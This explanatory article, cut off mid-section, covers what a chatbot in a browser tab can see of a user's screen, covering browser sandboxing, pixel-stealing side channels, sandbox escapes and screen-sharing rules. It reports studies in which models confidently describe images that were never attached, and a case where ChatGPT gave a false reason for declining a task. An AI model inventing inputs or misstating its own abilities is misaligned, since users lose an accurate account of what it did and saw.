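# What a chatbot in a browser tab can see of a computer, and what screen sharing and computer-use software change

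## What it means for a chatbot to see a screen

An AI chatbot is a program that answers messages with text from a large language model, a system trained on a very large amount of writing and, in most current products, on images as well. Well-known examples include ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google), which many people use through a web page. The model usually runs on the provider's servers rather than on the user's computer. It works on the text, images and files in a request, which a program on the user's computer, called the client, has to put there. The client can be a web page, a browser extension or an installed app.

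Whether a chatbot can see a screen depends mostly on what its client can collect. In an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, the user adds an image by choosing a file, dragging it in or pasting it, according to OpenAI's help pages. The company's Mac app can also capture any window from a menu of open windows once the user has allowed it to record the screen, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT macOS app*. A smaller model running on the user's own computer still gets only what its client passes to it.

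A web page in a browser tab is about the most restricted kind of client. With the user's permission, a client can collect more through screen sharing, remote-support software, browser extensions or computer-use agents (models connected to software that captures the screen and carries out their clicks and keystrokes).

### Five things on one desk

In this example, a browser window fills the left half of a laptop's screen. It has two tabs, with a chatbot in front and a bank's website behind it. The user is signed in to the bank, and the page shows the account balance. The right half of the screen shows a household budget in a desktop spreadsheet program, which completely covers a password manager's window. A notification has just appeared in the top corner with the first line of a message from the user's sister.

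The spreadsheet, the password manager and the browser are installed programs, which run directly on the operating system (such as Windows, macOS or Linux). The operating system shares the machine's memory, files, keyboard and display among them. A running program consists of one or more processes, each with its own memory, and the operating system normally stops one process from reading another's. A permission is a recorded approval that lets a program do something it can't do by default, such as use the microphone or record the screen.

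The chatbot and the bank are both web pages, which are documents with code that the browser fetches from a website and runs inside a tab. The browser tells sites apart by origin, meaning the scheme (normally https), host name and port number in the address. The chatbot and the bank have different origins, so the browser keeps each page from reading the other. A further set of restrictions, called a sandbox, keeps both from accessing the rest of the computer.

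Each of these programs draws only its own window, into its own piece of memory. Many times a second, a part of the operating system called the compositor stacks these pictures in order and combines them into the single image that the monitor shows. The browser's picture has the chatbot tab in front, so the bank page doesn't appear in it. The password manager has a window too, but the spreadsheet hides it. The chatbot page fills its own rectangle and never receives a copy of what surrounds it, though it can look up a few facts about the display, such as its width and height.

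### One message, from keyboard to server and back

Suppose the user types "Can I afford a new bicycle this month?" The operating system passes the keystrokes to the browser, because the browser's window has focus, and the browser passes them to the chatbot page. When the user presses Enter, the page's code puts the text in a request, along with any attached files, an identifier for the conversation and a token that identifies the account. The browser encrypts the request and sends it. The user's IP address goes with it, because the server can't reply without it.

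The provider's server then adds material of its own. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, describe how it combines the prompt with standing instructions, the chat history and stored memories into the context window, which is everything the model has in front of it when it writes. For the bicycle question that would be roughly:

- the new message, with any images or files the user attached
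- the earlier messages in the same conversation
- the provider's system prompt, which on Claude's web page supplies the current date at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts*
- memories from past chats, if the user has the feature switched on
- a few details of the user's setting: DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai page offers models from several companies, passes them the date, the time zone and the preferred units, and the nearest city only if the user switches that on

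Even when a user uploads a file, the chatbot may not receive all of it. OpenAI says that, for text documents, ChatGPT Enterprise includes as much relevant text as possible with the prompt and uses a search system to find text in the rest.

The model generates its reply piece by piece, the server streams it to the page, and the page displays it. In a plain browser tab, the model receives nothing from the bank tab, the spreadsheet, the password manager or the notification, so its reply can contain only general information about bicycle prices or a request for the user's figures.

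The provider holds more data than the model receives. *Privacy settings in ChatGPT*, by the security company Kaspersky, lists the IP address, browser type, device name, operating system and device identifiers among the data that OpenAI collects by default. Collecting an item doesn't mean that it enters the context window. DuckDuckGo's server, for example, receives the user's IP address, but DuckDuckGo says that it removes the address before sending anything to a model provider. OpenAI says that when ChatGPT uses an outside app that the user has connected, the app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, the IP address, language and time-zone settings and an approximate location.

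### Four things people call seeing

In the strongest sense, a chatbot sees a screen when it receives pixels: a person or program captures an image, and the image goes into the request. A screenshot of the right half of the desk would show the budget and the notification, but not the password manager underneath. It would also show only a single moment. DwightTurner complains in *Optional Live Screen Awareness for ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, that ChatGPT could not determine from screenshots whether some extra pictures in the interface had been there from the start.

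Software can also read a program's text and controls without any image. A browser assistant can read a web page's text directly, including paragraphs the user hasn't scrolled to yet. OpenAI's *Web Browsing Settings on ChatGPT Atlas*, the help page for its browser, describes a setting that lets users turn this access on or off for each site. The text only partly overlaps with what an image shows. It may include the formula behind a cell in the spreadsheet, which the image doesn't show, but almost nothing of a chart that is obvious in the image.

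The user can also tell the chatbot what is on the screen. If the user types "my balance is 1,900 and rent is due on Friday," the chatbot can discuss the balance as fluently as if it had the bank page open. Or the chatbot can guess, producing a likely description with no information about the screen at all. The replies can look identical to the user in all four cases, which causes most of the confusion about what a chatbot can see.

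A chatbot that can see a screen can't always control it, either. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes a feature that lets ChatGPT read the screen, click and type in apps the user allows. Sharing a screen during a voice call lets a chatbot see the screen but not click on anything. The screen may also not be the user's. ChatGPT agent, another OpenAI product, works from screenshots of its own virtual browser, and OpenAI says it takes none while the user takes over that browser to log in.

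Recording what a page displays is different from seeing it, and doesn't require a model. Jazlan and colleagues captured the network traffic of 20 chatbot sites while submitting the prompt "pregnancy test near me." Seventeen sites shared information with at least one third party. Three sent readable text of both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that lets a site's owner reconstruct what a visitor's page displayed. A company that the user never dealt with could therefore hold a copy of the chat. The study searched for the conversation and the user's identity, so it didn't test whether a chatbot page can reach other tabs, but it shows how much can leave the chatbot's own tab.

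### Why a plain tab can seem to see

A user uploaded a screenshot to ChatGPT, and the model cited the screenshot's exact number, which the user said they had never mentioned. The most likely explanation, given in AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Knew a User's Screenshot File Number*, is that Windows gives screenshots names like "Screenshot (47).png" and the filename is uploaded with the image. OpenAI did not comment, so this is an inference, but anyone can test it by renaming the file before uploading it. Unlike the filename, data embedded in the image may be lost. In a forum post, *Are C2PA metadata chunks intentionally stripped from images uploaded to ChatGPT?*, a user reports that the copy available in the chat no longer had the original's provenance data.

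Pasted text causes similar surprises. A block copied from a spreadsheet can include columns the user had hidden, and if the chatbot mentions one, it can feel like spying.

A chatbot that names the user's city probably got it from location data rather than from a map or weather widget on the screen. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use an approximate location from the IP address to give local results, while sharing the device's own location is optional and off by default. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe also lists security as a reason for working out the user's general area.

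Memory is harder to spot, because people forget what they told the chatbot in earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, distinguishes memories that the user asks the system to store from those it stores because it infers they may be useful. In OpenAI's example, a user once mentioned being vegan and living in San Francisco, so when they later ask for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT searches for vegan restaurants in San Francisco.

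The remaining explanation is a lucky guess. Somebody who asks in the last week of the month whether they can afford a bicycle quite likely has a budget or a bank page open. If the model writes "with your budget in front of you," it will be right often enough to unsettle people, who tend to forget the wrong guesses.

### Why its own answer is weak evidence

A chatbot asked whether it can see a user's screen might say yes even if the screen share is broken. In the Tom's Guide article *This is how to share your screen with ChatGPT*, the writer starts a screen share, asks ChatGPT whether it can see the screen, and continues once it confirms that it can. That answer was presumably correct, since the share was on.

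A language model cannot directly detect which inputs are connected. When asked whether it can see a screen, it bases its answer on its context window and its training text. The context window may contain an image or a system prompt that lists the client's tools. The training text includes descriptions of what chatbots can do, but many are old or about other products. If the system prompt describes the client's abilities clearly, the answer may well be right, but a model can also claim to see a screen when it can't or deny seeing one when it can.

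Cloudwards' *Viral ChatGPT Photo Geolocation Game Raises Privacy and Safety Concerns* reports that ChatGPT worked out where earlier photos were taken but declined when given a screenshot of an Instagram post. It said that it lacked "the capability to view images directly." Perhaps it was refusing on privacy grounds, but the explanation it gave was false.

Researchers have done more work on chatbots' false claims to see something, though with missing images rather than missing screens. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an image or hinting that one was missing. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions that evaluators often add,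 most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. They invented details such as car license plates and expiration dates. An image upload can therefore fail without anyone noticing.

Other results show much lower rates of invention. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*, a researcher named Vohra describes analyzing nearly 11,700 answers from Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini to medical questions that lacked their image. The models declined about 82% of the time because no image was attached, and invented a diagnosis 18% of the time. Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap, since extra instructions changed the rates so much in the *Mirage* experiments.

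Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview contains the closest thing to a test of whether models correctly report what they can access. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's summary of the card, the model responded honestly to 84.8% of prompts that called for a tool it lacked and 93.8% of prompts that referred to a missing attachment. The previous best scores were 61.8% and 80.8%. On a related measure, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that these newer models are less likely than earlier ones to "hallucinate inputs," which Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) explains as inventing or materially misrepresenting files or earlier messages. This is real progress, but a failure rate of about 15% on missing tools is high when someone's bank balance may depend on the answer, and few users know which model, with which system prompt,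 is answering them.

There is also a more general reason to be cautious about what a chatbot says it can see. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behavior across nine evaluations. The correlation between the predictions and what the models did was +0.04, close to zero. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave +0.16. What a model says about itself seems to be largely a theory of AI assistants. The study measured behavior, not access, so applying it to screens is a guess, though a natural one. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes information that a system contains from information that shapes its judgments about itself, and cites evidence that language models can contain information that doesn't shape those judgments. A model could in principle have a screenshot in its context window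 and still deny having one.

### The random-word test

A better test is to ask the chatbot for something it could only get from the screen. The user picks a word from a printed list by rolling dice, rather than thinking of one. They then type it in large letters into another program, but don't paste it into the chat, say it aloud or put it in a file name. Finally, they ask the chatbot which word is in that window.

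The randomness matters because models can often answer correctly without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on image benchmarks when the images were removed, so a correct remark about "the spreadsheet" is weak evidence that a chatbot can see the screen. The word lists used to make passphrases with five dice have 6⁵ = 7,776 entries, so a blind guess at one random word is right about once in 7,776 tries, and a guess at two words about once in 60 million.

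The question presumes that the chatbot can see the screen, which can lead it to make up an answer, so only the correct word counts as a pass, however confident the reply sounds. Running the test with sharing off is also a useful check, because a plain chatbot tab should fail every time. If it passes, the word reached the chatbot some other way.

Using a different word in each place also shows how far the chatbot's access extends. On the example desk, one word could go into a second browser tab in place of the bank, one into a spreadsheet cell, one into a harmless note in the password manager, and one into a message that the user sends to themselves to trigger a notification. A word drawn by hand in a paint program tests whether the chatbot receives the screen's pixels, since the drawing contains no text to read. If the user changes a word after sharing stops, a chatbot that gives the old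 word is working from its record of the conversation, and one that gives the new word still has access.

Passing the test is much stronger evidence than failing it. A model can miss a word because the letters were small, the capture was a second late or the window was on another monitor. The test also covers only what reaches the model, so a client that captured the screen but only stored the image would fail just like one that captured nothing. Telling the two apart requires checking what the browser and operating system allow the client to do.

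## How the browser keeps a page away from the desktop, and where that fails

Browser developers use different techniques to isolate the chatbot page from the bank's page and from the rest of the computer, so the first boundary can fail while the second holds. A hostile page that got past only the first could read the bank balance, but not the budget open beside it in another program.

Most details below are about Chromium, the open-source project from which Google builds Chrome and Microsoft builds Edge. Its developers publish unusually detailed design documents.

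### Keeping one page from reading another

A rule called the same-origin policy stops the chatbot and the bank from reading each other's pages. It restricts reading much more than displaying. If the bank allowed it, the chatbot's page could display the bank's page inside a frame, a rectangle that holds a second web page. The user would see the balance, but the chatbot's code couldn't read the text or the image. Attacks that steal pixels exploit this difference between what a page can display and what its code can read.

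The policy also doesn't restrict code that the chatbot's own site loads. When a page includes a script from an analytics company, the browser runs the script under the page's origin, so the script can read whatever the page can. A session-replay service such as Microsoft Clarity can get a readable copy of a chat this way.

Much of the code that enforces the policy runs in the renderer, the restricted process that runs a page's code. In Chromium's early versions, a framed page from another site shared a process with the page around it, so one bug could expose both. Chrome's developers now assume that determined attackers will find a way to take over a renderer. The Chromium paper *Site Isolation* supports this assumption with bug counts from five successive releases, Chrome 69 to 73. Despite years of developer training and automated testing, the renderer components in those releases had 10,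 5, 13, 13 and 15 known bugs that were potentially exploitable. Processor flaws such as Spectre add to the problem because they can let code read memory it shouldn't have access to, even if the browser has no bugs.

Chrome's response is site isolation, which puts pages from different sites into different renderer processes. The bank balance is never in the chatbot's process, so a script that read all of that process's memory wouldn't find it. If the chatbot's renderer requests the bank's page, the browser withholds the response unless the bank's server permits the sharing. This filter covers HTML, XML, JSON and PDF files. The browser process, which has more privileges than any renderer, also checks the messages that renderers send and can shut down a renderer that misbehaves.

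A site is larger than an origin because it ignores subdomains and port numbers. Google's chatbot at gemini.google.com and its mail service at mail.google.com have different origins but belong to the same site. Unless Google has given one of them its own process, Chrome may run both in one process, where only the same-origin policy separates them. Chrome's developers chose to isolate sites rather than origins because some older web pages depend on communicating across subdomains.

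Site isolation also depends on the device. Desktop Chrome has isolated all sites since version 67, and since version 77 it has also protected against renderers that an attacker fully controls. Isolating all sites uses about 10% to 13% more memory with many tabs open. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, Chrome on Android isolates only some sites, mainly those people log in to, and only on devices with about 2 GB of memory or more. Chrome on iPhones has no site isolation because it runs on Apple's WebKit engine. WebView, the component Android apps use to show web pages, also lacks it.

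OtterSec's *Patch Gap to Mobile Renderer RCE* (2026) describes a renderer takeover on a current phone. Samsung's browser on the Galaxy S25 shipped with a six-month-old version of V8, the Chromium component that runs JavaScript, so the flaws Google had since fixed were public knowledge. OtterSec's researchers used one of them to run their own code in the renderer, which let them cross the boundary between sites and reach other websites' data. They did not report getting past the separate boundary between the renderer and the rest of the phone.

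### Keeping the page away from the computer

The second boundary is the sandbox, which restricts whole processes. The operating system enforces it, so the details differ between Windows, macOS and Linux. In the Windows sandbox, Chromium's developers call the browser process the "broker" and each renderer a "target". Before starting a renderer, the broker sets that renderer's policy, a list of restrictions and exceptions that stays fixed while the renderer runs.

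A new renderer starts with nearly the rights of an ordinary program, because Windows has to load many files to start any process and a fully restricted process couldn't open them. When setup is done, and before it handles anything from the web, the renderer must call a function named LowerToken, which permanently gives up those rights. From then on, the developers treat the process as if hostile code were already running in it.

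Chromium's *Sandbox* describes four main Windows mechanisms, the first of which is a restricted token. Every Windows process carries a token that records which user and groups it acts for, and Windows checks the token when the process tries to open a file or another protected object. A renderer's token has no privileges, and Windows can use nearly all of the user's group memberships only to refuse access. The developers consider it "near impossible" to find anything that Windows will open for such a token. The budget file and the password manager's vault are therefore out of reach, provided they are on a drive that supports access control. The token can't protect files on a USB stick formatted as FAT32, because FAT32 has no access control.

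The renderer also runs inside a job object, a Windows container that imposes limits on a process. The limits include:

- no reading from or writing to the clipboard
- no global hooks, which programs use to receive the keystrokes and mouse movements meant for other programs
- no use of window handles (the references through which a program addresses a window) from outside the job
- no starting other processes, and no creating or switching desktops

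In that last item, "desktop" means a Windows object that holds a set of windows. A standard Windows installation has at least two, one for the user's work and one for the login screen. Programs on the same desktop can send messages to each other's windows with no security check, but they can't send messages to windows on another desktop. Chromium creates a third desktop, which is never visible, and runs all its renderers there. The Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explained the idea using the login screen, where ordinary programs can't steal the password because that screen has its own desktop. The extra desktop uses about 4 MB of memory.

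Integrity levels are the fourth mechanism. Windows ranks processes and objects from untrusted to system, and Chromium runs the browser process at medium and isolated renderers at untrusted. By default, these levels stop a process from changing a higher-level object but not from reading it, so they do little to keep data secret. Chromium's developers call them "a bit redundant" next to the other restrictions.

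Chromium makes Windows block every call from a renderer to win32k.sys, the part of the operating system's core, or kernel, that handles windows and graphics. The developers did this mainly to reduce the amount of kernel code a compromised renderer could attack.

This last measure probably does the most to stop a renderer from reading the screen. An ordinary Windows program copies the screen by calling graphics functions that depend on that part of the kernel, and in a renderer those calls fail. Even if one worked, the renderer runs on a desktop with none of the user's windows on it. The job object stops the renderer from reading the clipboard, which may hold a password the user has just copied from the password manager, and from setting a global hook, which would catch figures as the user types them into the spreadsheet. The token protects files, which is just as important in practice, because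 a program that can open the budget file can read it without copying the screen.

The broker still leaves some channels open so that the renderer can receive data and send back its output, which is mostly a picture of the page, according to Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ*. A more privileged process puts that picture on the screen. The renderer doesn't need to receive a picture of the rest of the screen for any of this.

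On macOS, Apple supplies the sandbox, and Chromium supplies a profile that denies access to everything except what it lists for each type of process. kerrnel and rsesek explain in *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc* that earlier versions let a process collect system resources before the restrictions took effect. Nobody knew exactly which resources a process had collected, and they changed with each macOS update. The newer design applies the profile before loading most of the browser's code.

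Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox* describes two layers. The first gives the renderer an empty, read-only file system and hides the network and other processes from it. The second is a filter that checks every request the renderer makes to the kernel and rejects any that aren't on a list of allowed requests. The renderer doesn't open files itself. The browser process opens them and passes the renderer a reference to each one, as the Google engineer Matt Denton explained in a reply to Jiang (2023), *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?*

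Firefox also runs web content in a process with few rights, so that an attacker who takes over that process doesn't get the whole system, according to Mozilla's *Sandbox Architecture*.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The case that a chatbot in a tab can't see the desktop can be written as three premises and a conclusion:

1. The page's code runs only in a renderer process.
2. A renderer process can't read the screen.
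3. The browser process gives a renderer no pixels from outside its page without asking the user.
4. Therefore, a chatbot in a browser tab can't see the desktop.

A page's JavaScript runs only in renderers, but the page can also supply drawing instructions, such as visual effects for part of the page. Chrome passes much of that work to the graphics processor through a separate GPU process. On Windows, this process has a looser sandbox than a renderer's (low integrity instead of untrusted). More importantly, the same graphics processor also handles other sites' pages. The page's code gets no access to their pixels, but its instructions run on shared hardware, which is enough for some of the attacks below. A few setups have effectively no sandbox. A developer can start Chromium with the sandbox switched off, and some older Android apps run all of the browser's code in a single process.

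The operating system determines whether a renderer can read the screen. Chromium's developers explain that code on Windows can't use the disk, keyboard or screen without a system call, which is a request to the kernel, and that the sandbox makes the kernel's security checks on these requests fail. The protection therefore depends on the kernel doing those checks correctly. The developers also list three conditions: the computer has no malware already, important files don't have badly configured permissions, and no other software weakens the system's security. Most home computers probably meet these conditions most of the time, but neither a web page nor the user can verify that.

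The premise about the browser process is the most demanding, because it should hold even when an attacker controls the renderer and can send the browser process forged messages. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* says that a hijacked renderer still shouldn't be able to read the text or pixels of a framed page from another site, read another site's passwords, or gain a permission such as microphone access without the user's consent. The browser assembles the visible tab outside the renderers, so it combines the bank's pixels with the chatbot's only in a process that neither site controls. When a site requests a permission, the browser process identifies the site from its own records and ignores any identity the renderer supplies.

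The same document describes gaps in these protections. The filter on network responses doesn't cover ordinary image files by default, so a hijacked renderer might obtain a scanned check from the bank's site if the bank's server didn't refuse the request. A hijacked renderer also isn't supposed to be able to press buttons in the browser's own windows, but it may be able to fake the click that some page features require before they will start. All of these protections are design goals. Google may pay people who find exceptions to them, which is good evidence of effort but also suggests that it expects exceptions to exist.

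Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the web page is the chatbot's only client. A user who has installed the same company's desktop app or browser extension may have given it access that the page lacks, and the model could then receive a screenshot even though the page's sandbox is working correctly. The argument supports a narrower conclusion, that the chatbot's page, in an up-to-date browser that nobody has attacked, gets no pixels from outside itself unless the user grants them.

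### What a page can read without asking

Without seeing the screen's pixels, any page can look up the screen's width and height, its scaling factor, the size of the browser window and usually the window's position. It can also check whether its tab is visible, and the browser notifies it when that changes or when the window gains or loses focus.

On the example desk, the chatbot page could detect that the browser fills the left half of the screen, which suggests that the user has something else open on the right. The page loses focus but stays visible if the user clicks on the spreadsheet, and becomes hidden if they switch to the bank's tab. These events don't identify what the user switched to, whether a bank, a game or another chatbot. But a page that recorded them could detect that the user typed "my balance is," left for 40 seconds, then came back and entered a number. Online exam sites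 use the same events to flag students who leave the test.

Some browsers limit this information. Tor Browser rounds the window size so that sites can't use it to recognize people. Chrome lets a page check whether there is more than one monitor, but asks the user before giving details of each.

The model receives none of this unless the page's code includes it in the request, and there seems to be little reason to include it for a question about a bicycle. Still, the page itself can get some information about the rest of the screen.

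### Working out pixels from timing

A side channel reveals a secret through a by-product of handling it, such as the time taken. In 2013, the security researcher Paul Stone showed that a web page could use one to read another site's pixels. The attacking page put the other site in a frame and applied a visual effect to it. Browsers allow this because the page can't read the result. But the effect took longer on some colors than on others, so the page could work out the color of a single pixel by timing the effect. Browser developers responded by rewriting the effects to take the same time for every color.

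*GPU.zip*, by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, describes a way around that defense. Modern graphics processors compress images as they move them in and out of memory, without any request from software, and a plain image compresses much better than a noisy one. The attack isolates one pixel of the framed page, turns it pure black or white, and enlarges it to fill a large square. It then repeatedly multiplies the square by random noise. A black square stays black and compresses well, while a white one turns into noise and doesn't. The noisy square causes more memory traffic, which slows the drawing and disturbs the processor's cache, and the attacking page can measure either effect with an ordinary timer.

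The amount of data a processor moves per frame can vary greatly with the image. In a test outside the browser, an AMD processor moved about 9 MB per frame for a black image and 1,214 MB for a random one. An Intel processor moved 525 MB for the black image and 1,063 MB for the random one.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on nine devices by using it to read a framed checkerboard 48 pixels square. It recovered between 0.2 and 6.2 pixels per second. Accuracy was above 90% on every device except a Google Pixel 6 phone, where it was 68.6%, not far above the 50% that guessing would give. They also used it to read a real secret, the username that Wikipedia shows to logged-in users. This took 30 minutes on the AMD machine, with 97% of pixels correct, and 215 minutes on an Intel one, with about 98% correct.

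At these speeds, a page could steal something small. A bank balance might cover 60 by 15 pixels, or 900 in all, and would take about two and a half minutes to steal at the fastest rate and 75 minutes at the slowest. A full screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels would take almost four days at the fastest rate and four months at the slowest, and the screen would have to stay unchanged the whole time.

The attack can read only a page that the attacker has loaded into a frame, so it couldn't capture a full screen. On the example desk, it would load a second copy of the bank's page rather than read the open tab, and it would rely on the browser to send the cookies that keep the user logged in. A bank can prevent this by telling browsers not to show its pages in other sites' frames, and most sensitive sites already do so, according to the project's website, *GPU.zip*. The spreadsheet, the password manager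 and the notification aren't web pages, so they can't be loaded into a frame.

No maker of graphics processors had committed to a fix by September 2023, six months after the researchers told them about the attack, and Google was still deciding what to do about Chrome. One maker had replied that software should solve the problem. The attack didn't work in Firefox or Safari, which don't meet all of its conditions, but *Pixel Thief* (O'Connell, Aben Sour and colleagues, 2024) presented a related attack that works in Firefox as well as Chrome. *EXAM* (2025) then described one on Apple's M-series chips that gets past both the constant-time effects and a later security fix. This attack infers the color of a pixel from how much of a shared cache the graphics processor is using. Each repair so far has removed one measurable difference, and researchers have then found another. A site that doesn't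 let other pages embed it in a frame avoids all of these attacks.

Pixnapping, a 2025 attack on Android phones, comes closer to reading a screen, but it runs from an installed app rather than a web page. According to The Hacker News' *Pixnapping Android Flaw* (2025), the app uses ordinary Android functions to make another app draw its content, places a stack of semi-transparent layers on top, and infers the pixels underneath through a hardware side channel. This is similar to Stone's attack on framed pages, but the target can be another app, such as Google Authenticator, which shows the six-digit codes many people use as a second login step.

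Those codes usually change every 30 seconds, so the attack has to be quick. The researchers tried to steal 100 codes on each of several phones. The results, as quoted in *Hackers can steal 2FA codes and private messages from Android phones*, were:

| Phone | Full code recovered | Average time per code |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel 6 | 73% | 14.3 seconds |
| Pixel 7 | 53% | 25.8 seconds |
| Pixel 8 | 29% | 24.9 seconds |
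| Pixel 9 | 53% | 25.3 seconds |

On a Samsung Galaxy S25, there was too much noise to recover a code in time. The success rates on the Pixels were far higher than the one-in-a-million chance of guessing a six-digit code blindly.

Google released a partial fix in September 2025, promised a second for December and said it knew of no real attacks using the technique. It is less clear whether the second fix arrived. The December security bulletin from Google (2025), which was revised until March 2026, doesn't list Pixnapping's identifier, CVE-2025-48561. The fix could have gone out under another number or in a bulletin for particular devices.

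For a chatbot in a browser tab, Pixnapping is mostly a reason to be careful about saying that a page "can't" see the rest of the screen. Phone apps aren't supposed to see each other's pixels either, and for years most people would have said they couldn't, but Pixnapping showed that they can.

### Getting out of the sandbox

An attacker normally needs two flaws to get from a web page to the whole desktop. One lets them run their own code in the renderer, as OtterSec's researchers did on the Samsung phone. The other lets that code escape the sandbox.

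Criminals and spies do find pairs of flaws that let them take over the renderer and then escape the sandbox. In March 2025, Kaspersky reported on a campaign it named Operation ForumTroll, in which attackers emailed conference invitations to people at Russian media outlets, universities and government bodies. Opening the link in Chrome on Windows was enough to infect the computer. Kaspersky recovered the code that escaped the sandbox, but not the code that took over the renderer. The escape relied on a logic error in how Chrome passed handles between its processes, CVE-2025-2783, which Google fixed the same month. Mozilla's developers then found and fixed a similar error in Firefox for Windows.

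The case fits a weakness that Chromium's own documents describe. A renderer can open almost nothing itself, so it depends on handles from the browser process, and a single handle that grants too much access can bypass the protections of the token, the job object and the separate desktop together. The developers argue that the code for passing messages and handles is much smaller than a browser engine and so easier to get right. That seems correct, but ForumTroll shows that this code can still contain mistakes.

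Code can also escape the sandbox through a flaw in the operating system. The kernel enforces the sandbox, so the sandbox can't protect against a bug in the kernel. Code that escapes by either route can typically do what an installed program can, including reading the user's files and, where the operating system allows it, capturing the screen.

Keeping the browser up to date is the main thing a user can do about this. It doesn't help against a flaw that only the attackers know about, as in the first days of ForumTroll, but it closes the kind of gap that OtterSec found.

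### Other software inside the browser

Some programs insert their own code into the browser's processes. Antivirus products are the usual example, and the Chromium project singles them out as a source of new weaknesses. The inserted code can also end up in the renderers, where the sandbox imposes restrictions its developers didn't expect. At best the code malfunctions, and at worst it opens a back door that a hostile page could use to get from the renderer to other processes or the file system.

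Chromium now blocks several of the usual methods of injecting code. On current versions of Windows, its renderers can load only code with an approved signature, and the older mechanisms that let one program add itself to all others don't work on them. The browser process is protected less strictly.

Software that can insert itself into a browser is already running on the computer, usually with at least the user's own rights, so it can often capture the screen directly. The greater danger from an antivirus program that does this is that it would weaken the sandbox for every page the user visits, not that it would let a chatbot see the screen. Browser extensions differ because the browser loads them by design and the user grants them access to pages.

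### Why this isn't how chatbots get their input

Apart from the freely available facts about the window, every failure described above needs a flaw and someone willing to exploit it. Exploiting one would be a strange choice for a chatbot company. The timing attacks read a few pixels per second from framed pages, and most banks don't let other sites frame theirs. A sandbox escape would expose everything, but the company would be breaking into its own customers' computers with code that any security researcher could download from its website. The company can instead put a button on the page that opens the browser's screen-sharing prompt, and many users will click it.

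If a chatbot in a plain tab mentions the household budget, pasted text or a lucky guess is a much more likely explanation than an attack. An attack is somewhat more plausible if the chatbot site is fake or has been broken into, because the page could then attack the browser like any other hostile page. The sandbox exists for such cases, and it restricts a chatbot's page as tightly as any other.

The sandbox doesn't restrict what the user hands over. A renderer can't read the clipboard, but when the user presses Ctrl+V in the chat box, the browser process reads it and passes the contents to the page. A renderer can't open the budget file either, but if the user picks that file in the upload window, the page gets all of it, including sheets the user had forgotten about.

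## Sharing the screen from a web page

Pasting and uploading give a page one item at a time. A page can also request live video of the screen through a function called getDisplayMedia. Video-meeting sites depend on it, and a few chatbots use it. The rules are in *Screen Capture* (2026), a working draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Desktop browsers have offered the function for years, though the standard is unfinished.

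### What happens when a page asks

Suppose the chatbot page on the example desk has a "Share screen" button. When the user clicks it, the page calls getDisplayMedia. Under the July 2026 draft, the browser then does the following:

1. It checks that the user has just clicked or pressed a key on the page, and refuses if not.
2. It checks that the page is asking for video, with or without sound, and isn't insisting on properties such as an exact width.
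3. It checks that the page is active and has focus. It then uses up the click, so that one click can't lead to a series of prompts.
4. It shows a picker with the surfaces the user could share, and waits as long as the user takes to answer.
5. It gives the page one video track of the chosen surface, and at most one audio track.
6. It displays an indicator while the capture is running.

Chrome began requiring the click later than Firefox and Safari did. In *Intent to Remove*, Beaufort (2022) announced that Chromium would start requiring it, probably in Chrome 111, because malicious sites could abuse prompts that users hadn't asked for. Almost no sites relied on the old behavior.

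The picker offers three kinds of display surface: a browser tab or window, another application's window, and a whole monitor. W3C's *Screen Sharing* (2014), a set of slides from a working group meeting, also lists an entire application with all its windows, marked "at risk." The current draft has dropped that option, which was probably wise. Eric Rescorla, an author of internet security standards, warned in a 2013 note that people who shared an application often thought they were sharing one window, and had other sensitive documents open in the same program. *Notes on security for browser-based screen/application sharing* (Jennings, 2013) quotes the note in full.

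The page has little influence over the picker. It can indicate a preference, such as for windows, and the browser may list those first, but the user must still be able to choose any surface. If a page could limit the list to monitors, someone who wanted help with one spreadsheet would have to share a whole monitor or nothing. The draft also strongly recommends that browsers steer users away from sharing a monitor.

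A chatbot can ask the browser to leave monitors out of the screen-sharing picker. The browser may ignore this request, so the chatbot can also check whether it received a monitor and, if so, stop the capture.

Once the capture is running, the page can't switch to another tab, window or screen unless the user approves the change through the browser, for example with a button that shares a different tab. Closing a shared window ends the video. An embedded page from another site, such as an advertisement, can't open the picker unless the page around it gives it permission.

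### Why the browser forgets the answer

When a user lets a site use the camera, the browser can remember that permission and not ask again. The draft forbids browsers from remembering permission to share the screen, though they may remember a refusal.

A camera mostly shows the same room, but a screen can show something different an hour later. Someone who shares a spreadsheet on Monday has agreed to show a spreadsheet. If the browser stored that as permission for any later capture, the page could start a new one on Tuesday while the user's bank page is in view. It also isn't clear what the browser would store, because the user chooses a particular screen, window or tab, and Monday's window may no longer exist.

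The page can't read the list in the picker. It can ask the browser for a list of cameras and microphones, but the draft keeps display surfaces off that list because they "would reveal too much information about the host system." If a page could read the window titles on the example desk, it could learn the name of the user's bank, which password manager they use and that they have a file called "Budget after divorce," all without capturing the screen.

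Before the user chooses what to share, the page can detect only whether any video or audio source exists. Afterwards, it can also read the type and size of the chosen surface. The browser does not notify the page when other windows open or close.

### Covered windows and hidden tabs

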